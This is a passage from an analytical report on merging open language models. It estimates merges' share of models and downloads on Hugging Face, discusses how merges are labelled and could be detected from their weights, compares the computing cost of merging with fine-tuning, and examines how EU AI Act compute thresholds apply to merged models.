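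All these figures cover image and speech models as well as language models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that merging is about 35 times more common in language processing than in computer vision, so its share among language models should be higher than 2.2%.

It is hard to say how much higher the share is. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) catalogued 1.86 million models and found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives. It left merges out of its analysis of family resemblance because a model with two parents doesn't fit into a family tree. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same data and counted links between text-generating parent models and their derivatives. Of 45,106 such links, 11,594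 (26%) were merges.

That number is much too high as a share of models, because a merged model has a link to each of its parents. If each has three parents, 11,594 links would mean about 3,800 merged models, or 10% of the derivatives. The data also contain only 97 adapter links, although adapters are the largest category on the site. If text models had adapters and fine-tunes in the same proportion as in Wei and colleagues' count, merging's share would be about 6%. This estimate is rough and depends on both assumptions, but a share between 2% and 10% seems likely for language models.

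### Counting downloads

In a count of models, a merge that nobody used counts as much as one with a million users. This matters a lot on Hugging Face, where *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for only 2.4% of downloads.

The sample for measuring use was the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. It contained 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators read each model's documentation and recorded how its developers had made it. The table gives the share of downloads that went to models made with each method.

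| Method | 2022 or earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Quantization | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

The 1.3% is a share of all downloads in the sample, including those of base models, while the 2.2% is a share of derivatives only, so comparing them doesn't show whether a typical merge is more or less popular than a typical fine-tune. Counts are more useful for estimating how many merged models might need testing. Testing the 14,455 in Wei and colleagues' count one after another, at an hour each, would take about 20 months. Downloads are more useful for judging how many people a faulty merge could affect.

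The sample covers only the most popular models, so it would miss merges with a few hundred downloads each, even if there were many of them. It is also so small that one or two very popular merges could account for much of a year's share.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, but automatic software tests still download some old models repeatedly. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, so heavy use of a hosted merge, such as one of TNG's Chimera models, would barely affect download counts.

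### Do merged models have more influence?

Horwitz and colleagues measure a model's influence by adding its downloads to those of everything made from it. If a merge has 1,000 downloads, its quantized copy 5,000 and a fine-tune of it 500, its influence is 6,500. Merged language models had on average 30% more influence than non-merged models made from the same parent.

The measure makes sense because a model's own downloads can greatly understate its importance. For half of the models with descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. But as Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge, the 30% figure doesn't show that merging makes a model influential. People tend to merge models that are already doing well, and many of them promote the result. The siblings may also include quantized copies, which would make the merges look better by comparison, since 99.4% of quantized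 models have no descendants.

Even taken at face value, the effect would leave merging with a small share of derivatives. If every merged model had 30% more influence than every other derivative, weighting by influence would raise merging's share from 2.2% to 2.9%.

Wei and colleagues measured something related and got a less flattering result. For each model, they looked at what people built in the 90 days after its release. They counted new models derived only from it (X), only from its parents (Z), or from both (Y), and computed

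index = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

A score of 1 means everyone moved on to the new model, and −1 means everyone kept building on its parents. If there are three new models in the first group, two in the second and one in the third, the score is (3 − 2)/6, or 0.17. The average over 29,286 models was −0.53. Fine-tuned models scored highest overall, while merged models clustered more towards the negative end, with a small group of exceptions.

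This index is somewhat unfair to merges, because a new model counts against a merge if it derives from any of the merge's parents. New derivatives of three popular models would all count against a merge of those three. The two findings can also both be true, since a merge may get many downloads even if few people build on it.

### How a model gets the merge label

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, a model's uploader names one or more base models in a text file, and the site infers from this whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. The documented way to declare a merge is to list two or more base models, though uploaders can also state the relationship themselves. Hugging Face doesn't inspect the weights to determine how a model was made.

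The most obvious problem is that most uploaders don't name a parent model. Horwitz and colleagues put the share who do at under 30%, and in Wei and colleagues' data the 653,042 derivatives are 26% of all models. The count therefore leaves out about 1.9 million models. If 1% of these were merges, the number of merged models would more than double.

Fine-tunes and adapters are missing as well, so merging's share isn't necessarily too low. Horwitz and colleagues note that people make many merges with a few popular software libraries, which usually write the parents' names into the documentation automatically. If this makes merges better documented than other derivatives, their true share is below 2.2%.

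Other errors clearly hide merges:

- A quantized copy of a merge counts as quantized. In *Add base_model*, a 2024 discussion on the site, a user who publishes quantized models asked how to record both facts. The advice was to name only the immediate parent. Many people run language models in quantized form, so much of the use of merged models probably counts as use of quantized ones. Longpre and colleagues' figures have the same gap, since they told their annotators to record only the methods used in a model's latest derivation.
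- A fine-tune of a merge counts as a fine-tune, even if most of its abilities came from the merge.
- A self-merge has only one real parent. The 120-billion-weight version of Llama 3 lists the same model seven times, and a program that removes duplicates would see an ordinary derivative.

A trained model can also look like a merge if its page lists several parents. Wei and colleagues' illustration of the network shows Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which takes both images and text, as a merge because its page names an image model and a Qwen language model as parents. Nvidia joined the two models and trained the result. Their weights couldn't have been averaged because the models have different architectures.

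The network's largest connected group holds 43.7% of the models and includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which have different architectures and were pretrained separately. At least one link in the chain connecting them must therefore represent something other than ordinary fine-tuning or averaging.

Cebrian's data suggest that this error is uncommon among language models, at least for systems like Eagle. Only 12 of the 11,594 merge links from text-generating parents led to a model that works with images and text. There may still be other kinds of false merge, such as a text model whose uploader listed both the model they fine-tuned and that model's own parent.

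Published summaries can add errors. One public monthly table counts derivatives for the 20 organizations whose models have the most, and lists zero merges for all of them. This can't be right, because people have merged derivatives of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for years. The table puts about 6,000 models under "other", and some of these may be the missing merges. Totals also vary with what is counted. Hugging Face (2026) gives Qwen more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag.

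### Detecting merges from the weights

A better count would check the weights themselves. For a plain average or task arithmetic, the test is simple. Compute the task vectors of the suspect model (t) and its possible parents (t₁, t₂ and so on), and look for coefficients that satisfy

t = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + ….

The two parents from the earlier example had task vectors (+0.40, 0, −0.05, −0.20) and (+0.20, −0.40, +0.01, +0.30). Suppose a suspect model's task vector is (+0.30, −0.20, −0.02, +0.05). Only the second parent changed weight 2, so c₂ must be 0.5. Weight 1 then requires c₁ to be 0.5 as well. These coefficients also match weights 3 and 4 exactly, even though neither weight was used to find them. A real model has billions of weights to check against only a handful of coefficients, so a close match could hardly be a coincidence. If someone had fine-tuned the suspect model instead, no coefficients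 would fit.

Other merging methods need different tests. Repeated layers are easy to find because they are exact copies. In a TIES merge, each weight's change from the base model should be zero or a fixed multiple of either one parent's change or the average of several parents' changes. If a merge used different coefficients in each layer, the test has to treat each layer separately. Further training or quantization after the merge would make the match less exact.

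The hard part is finding the right parents among hundreds of thousands of candidates. Horwitz and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring the distance between models' weights, using only 100 sampled neurons from each, and using upload dates to decide which of two related models came first. This identified the correct parents for 79% to 85% of models in three small model families. But the method relied on documentation for the parents of merges, and the researchers describe finding several parents from weights alone as largely unexplored. Fingerprinting methods can already place a merge in the right family, so they could narrow the search.

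Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models that others had built on and found that 1,612 of these parents had disappeared from the site. A weight test would therefore miss some merges, and its count would be a minimum.

Testing a random sample of 1,000 language models with no recorded parent would be enough for a useful estimate. If 2% of the sample were merges, the true share would probably be between about 1% and 3%, not counting merges that the test missed. Sampling in proportion to downloads would similarly estimate merging's share of use.

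### Why did the share of downloads fall?

Longpre and colleagues remark that merging has not become more popular, but they don't investigate why. The explanations below are conjecture.

Downloads of merged models may have grown more slowly than other downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 339 million downloads of major open language models up to March 2025 and 2.04 billion a year later. With growth like that, merged models could gain users every month and still lose share. But for slower growth to explain the whole drop from 3.8% to 1.4%, all other downloads in the sample would have had to grow 2.8 times as fast as downloads of merges within a year.

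The 2023 figure may also have little to do with language models. Text generators received 11.0% of downloads that year, and image generators 27.9%. If all the merges had been text generators, they would have made up a third of that category's downloads, which seems far too high for a technique that language-model users were only starting to adopt. Stable Diffusion users were also merging image-model checkpoints at the time, so much of the later fall could reflect changes in which image models were popular.

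Merged models' share of downloads was already much lower in 2024 than in 2023, even though they did well on the Open LLM Leaderboard in early 2024. Ranking well doesn't seem to have brought them many users, so the leaderboard's decline probably doesn't explain their falling share.

The shift from Mistral to Qwen as the favourite base model might have played a part. Lambert and Brand found that European models, mainly Mistral's, fell from 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, while Qwen's share rose from 1% to 69%. Mistral 7B was a popular starting point for merges. Qwen comes in many more versions, but its fine-tunes don't appear to have fewer compatible partners as a result. The public table that lists no merges includes 28,908 fine-tunes of 271 Qwen models and 4,388 of 55 Mistral models, an average of about 107 per Qwen model and 80 per Mistral model.

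Merging may also have moved into the organizations that train models, as with Llama 3, Command A and Olmo 3. People who download these are using merged models, but the site would normally label them as base models or fine-tunes. Testing the weights wouldn't reveal these merges either, unless the developer had published the parent models.

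## Do these methods bring the cost of improving a model close to zero?

Combining abilities that others have already trained into public models costs almost nothing in computing. Creating a new ability still takes training and data, and a merge needs testing before anyone relies on it. But fine-tuning a small model is also cheap, so merging saves less money than you would expect from the difference in computation.

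### How merging software works

*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the popular toolkit mergekit as usable without any coding experience. The user writes a short configuration file that names the parent models, the merging method and settings such as each parent's share, then runs one command. The configuration file for *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, a merge on the Hugging Face model hub, is 433 bytes long, and the files for the merge take up 16.1 gigabytes.

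The program works in four steps:

1. It reads the configuration file and lists every operation the merge needs, such as averaging two particular matrices.
2. It puts the operations in an order that keeps as little as possible in memory at any moment.
3. It loads the matching matrices from each model, computes the new one, and discards whatever it no longer needs.
4. It saves the merged model to disk, along with a draft description page for the model hub.

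Memory use therefore depends mainly on the size of the largest matrix, not the size of the whole model. In Llama 3 8B, the largest is the embedding matrix, with 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers. It takes up about 1 gigabyte at 16 bits per number, while the whole model takes up 16 gigabytes.

According to the documentation for Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a merge can run entirely on an ordinary processor, or on a graphics card with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. But in *MeroTune*, Faroz (2026) ran out of memory on an 8-gigabyte card during a TIES merge of models with only 1.5 billion weights, and used the processor instead.

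Mergekit is free under version 3 of the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). Arcee AI had switched to a more restrictive licence to stop large competitors from selling the software without an agreement. Atkins (2025) explains in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* that the custom terms made companies hesitate, and Arcee AI went back to the LGPL on 31 October 2025. Companies can use mergekit in commercial products, but if they distribute a modified version of the library, they must release their changes under the same licence. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a directory of software projects, still listed mergekit under the LGPL in October 2026.

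### What the arithmetic costs

Suppose someone merges two fine-tuned models of 8 billion weights by task arithmetic. The program reads three 16-gigabyte files, the two models and their base, and writes one of the same size. For each weight, it does two subtractions to get the task vectors, an addition to combine them, a multiplication by the coefficient, and an addition to the base. That makes 5 × 8 billion, or 4 × 10¹⁰, operations. TIES also trims changes and compares signs, so 10¹¹ is a reasonable round figure for merging in general.

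The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common estimate of the operations it takes to train a language model:

C ≈ 6PD,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and computing the gradients takes about four more. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

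The next table repeats the calculation for a mixture-of-experts model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. It assumes 8 bits per weight and a simple weighted average, which doesn't need the base model. Download times assume a connection of 100 megabits per second.

| | 8 billion weights | 671 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data to read | 48 GB | 1.3 TB |
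| Data to write | 16 GB | 0.7 TB |
| Time to download the models | About an hour | About 30 hours |
| Operations to merge | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Operations to fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The small merge takes about 50 million times less computation than the fine-tuning run, but it saves only a few dollars. In one worked example, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the fine-tuning run takes 2.7 chip-hours, which costs about $5 at $2 an hour. Real runs are often less efficient, but even at three times the price, few people would choose merging just to save money. They may choose it because they don't have 100 million tokens of good training data.

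For the 671-billion-weight model, the same calculation gives about 12 chip-hours, or $25. The difficulty is getting access to the hardware. Fine-tuning every weight in the standard way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight for the weights, gradients and bookkeeping. That is nearly 11 terabytes, or about 134 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Adapter training needs much less memory, but the chips still have to hold the whole model. A merge needs only a computer with enough disk space, and downloading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic.

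### What testing and searching cost

A blind merge, in which someone picks two models and a default setting and never tests the result, is almost free. A searched merge costs more. The next table estimates the cost of several searches with an 8-billion-weight model, assuming 1,000 test questions, 300 tokens per answer, and two operations per weight per token. The adapter in the table is trained with three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training it takes about four operations per weight per token, instead of the six needed to train the whole model, because the original weights stay frozen.

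| Step | Operations | Multiple of one merge |
|---|---|---|
| One merge, untested | 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Testing one merge | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 50,000 |
| Testing 21 values of a shared coefficient | 10¹⁷ | 1 million |
| Testing 69 combinations of TIES settings | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 million |
| Evolutionary search with 1,000 recipes | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 50 million |
| Training an adapter on 1,000 examples | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 500,000 |
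| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 50 million |

The search with 1,000 recipes is about as large as the one that produced the Japanese mathematics model. By this estimate, such a search takes as much computation as fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, and about 100 times as much as training an adapter on the same problems. It may also take more chip-hours than training that uses the same amount of computation, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train.

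Searching is still cheap for small models. The day-long search on a gaming graphics card that Crisostomi describes would use roughly 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few dollars.

Reasoning models cost much more to test. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens instead of 300, every test in the table takes over 30 times as much computation. Larger models also cost more to test. At $2 per chip-hour, an eight-accelerator cluster like those Klagges and colleagues used costs $16 an hour, so testing 50 candidates for an hour each would cost $800. Nearly all of their merges worked, so they could at least compare good candidates instead of spending their budget on broken ones.

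Finding suitable parent models also takes work, even with thousands of fine-tuned models available. Faroz wanted two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B with different strengths. Three candidates were unusable because one had a different tokenizer, one existed only as an adapter, and one was a different type of model. Faroz then tested five others in their own languages. A pair qualified only if each model beat the base in its own language and did no better than the base in the other model's language. The only pair that qualified was a Japanese model and one for Indonesian and coding.

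Even that pair was doubtful, because the screening test had only 100 questions per language. On the full set of 450 Indonesian questions, the Indonesian model scored 53.6%, the same as the base model, so this test showed no advantage in Indonesian that it could add to the merge.

Faroz also merged the pair with mergekit's TIES and DARE methods, using equal shares and no tuning:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Indonesian | Japanese |
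|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.1% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| Indonesian and coding parent | 61.3% | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| Japanese parent | 56.7% | 45.6% | 60.2% |
| TIES merge | 55.3% | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| DARE with TIES | 46.5% | 35.3% | 31.8% |

Both merges scored below the base model and both parents on all three tests. Someone who published either merge without testing it would have spent almost nothing but released a model worse than the ones they started with.

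Once a merge is in use, running it costs far more than building it. In late May 2025, one hosting service was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day with the first Chimera model, according to Klagges and colleagues. At two operations per active weight for each token, that is about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a day. The service would have used as much computation every hour and a half as the fine-tuning run in the first table. For a popular model, shorter answers can therefore save far more money than merging saves on training.

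### Weighing the cost against the benefit

Building a merge takes almost no computation, but confirming a small gain from it takes a lot. Merging public models at random gained about one point at best. Suppose two models each get about 70% of questions right, and someone wants to measure a one-point difference between them with a standard error of half a point. Each model would have to answer about 17,000 separate questions, which takes about 800,000 times as much computation as the merge. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, since they will agree on most of them, but the test would still take far more computation than the merge.

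A large gain is much easier to confirm. Adding Basque to Llama 3.1 Instruct by task arithmetic raised its score by about 12 points, and a test of fewer than 150 questions could measure that gain with a typical error of six points. The merge itself costs about the same whether the gain is large or small, but for the Basque merge, somebody had already paid to train one parent model in a skill the other lacked.

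Two experiments compared merging with training on the same examples, and they gave opposite results. The searched merge beat fine-tuning in Japanese mathematics, though the search probably took many times more computation. Yang, Huang and colleagues found that training usually beat tuning the merging coefficients. Neither experiment gave both methods the same computing budget, so they don't show which method gives more improvement per dollar.

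The two results are compatible. Merging has an advantage when a parent model has had training that the user could not reproduce from a small set of examples. When the user's own examples cover most of what the model needs to learn, a cheap adapter is likely to do as well or better.

People's time may cost more than any of this computing. If someone whose time costs $50 an hour spends a day choosing parent models, writing a test and reading the outputs, that is $400, compared with $5 for the fine-tuning run.

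### How much skill it takes

A novice can make a merge without knowing what a task vector is. Goddard and colleagues describe a web page for mergekit where the user picks a ready-made configuration file, enters a Hugging Face access code and a name for the new model, and clicks a button. The site runs the merge on its own hardware and uploads the result.

Choosing well is harder. Goddard and colleagues used four methods to merge the same two parents, Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model and Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2:

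| Model | US medical licensing questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 35.9% | 46.4% |
| Meditron | 38.4% | 33.1% |
| Linear average | 39.1% | 48.4% |
| SLERP | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| TIES | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| DARE with TIES | 36.4% | 41.2% |

The choice of method changed the general knowledge score by more than seven points. The linear average and SLERP scored above both parents on all six tests, although some of the leads were small enough to be chance. The DARE merge scored below the better parent on all six. All four merges ran without a problem, so only testing could show which ones were worth keeping. The simplest method did well, which is encouraging for novices, but one pair of old models is weak evidence for a general rule.

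A single number in the configuration file can also ruin a model. Faroz tried adding the full change from both parents instead of giving them shares that add up to 1. The MMLU score fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These merges included an extra trained correction to the attention layers, but the result fits the collapses other researchers have seen at high coefficients.

Mergekit automates some of the technical work. If the parents have different tokenizers, it can combine their vocabularies. When one parent lacks a token, mergekit fills in that token's numbers from the base model or from a parent that has it. It can also choose the most common chat template, the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These features let more merges run, but the parent that lacked a token still wasn't trained to use it, and a template that suits one parent may work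 poorly with the other.

On a sales page for its paid support, Arcee AI says the best merges require "deep expertise and precision". The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but the results above support a weaker version of it. The most useful skills are knowing what each parent model is good at and writing a test that measures what the user wants.

Coding agents should be able to do most of the mechanical work, because writing a configuration file, running a command, scoring the result and changing a number are ordinary programming tasks. They can use the score to check whether the last change helped. Agents could also read hundreds of model pages to find compatible parents. But there seems to be little direct evidence of how well they do this, and an agent that keeps merging to raise one benchmark score could repeat the Open LLM Leaderboard's problems much faster. A good experiment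 would give novices, specialists and coding agents the same goal and computing budget, then score their merges on tests that none of them had seen.

### Rules that depend on training compute

Some AI regulation uses training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. According to the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models). The guidelines' one indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

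Pretraining the 7-billion-weight Olmo model on 5.93 trillion tokens, for example, took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations by the Commission's formula. A third of that is 8 × 10²², about 800 billion times the 10¹¹ operations in a merge. Even if all the tests in a large evolutionary search counted, the total would fall short of that third by a factor of more than 10,000. For larger models, Klagges and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ operations per weight, while averaging two models takes three operations per weight.

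A person who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it instead uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ otherwise. Every merge uses far less compute than either threshold.

Other methods besides merging also fall below the threshold. To reach it with Olmo, someone would have to fine-tune all the weights on about 2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify, and calls the criterion forward-looking because it expects modifications to use more compute over time. It also reasons that modifying a model usually means training it on more data. That reasoning doesn't apply to training-free methods, which can still change a model's behaviour a great deal.

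Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by a law firm, notes that factors other than compute could also make a change significant. On that reading, a merge that gave a model a dangerous new ability could make whoever made the merge a provider, however little compute it took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

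The criterion appears to be unchanged in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's summary, covers the amendments that took effect in July and mentions no change to the criterion. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break the rules.

The guidelines mention merging only where they explain how to count training compute. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and developers must include the compute used to train any weights they combined. This provision probably matters most to companies that merge their own checkpoints before release, since they are already the provider. Developers don't have to count the compute that trained a teacher model used for distillation, so merging and distillation can give very different totals.

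The guidelines don't make clear how to count a base model that the parents share. Suppose a base took 6 × 10²⁴ operations and two fine-tuned versions took another 10²⁴ each. Counting the base once gives a total of 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the limit, while counting it once for each parent gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Counting the base once makes more sense, because the developer trained it only once.

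They also leave open whether the compute used to fine-tune the parent models counts as "used for the modification". If it does, someone who merged ten models on a laptop, each fine-tuned with 5% of the base model's compute, would exceed the one-third threshold and could become a provider without training anything. If it doesn't, almost no merge will exceed the threshold, however capable the resulting model is.

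A rule based on measured capabilities would avoid this problem, and the Commission's broader test of significant change already allows for one. But somebody would have to measure those capabilities. A hobbyist who made the merge in an afternoon is unlikely to, and the developers of the parent models may not know the merge exists.
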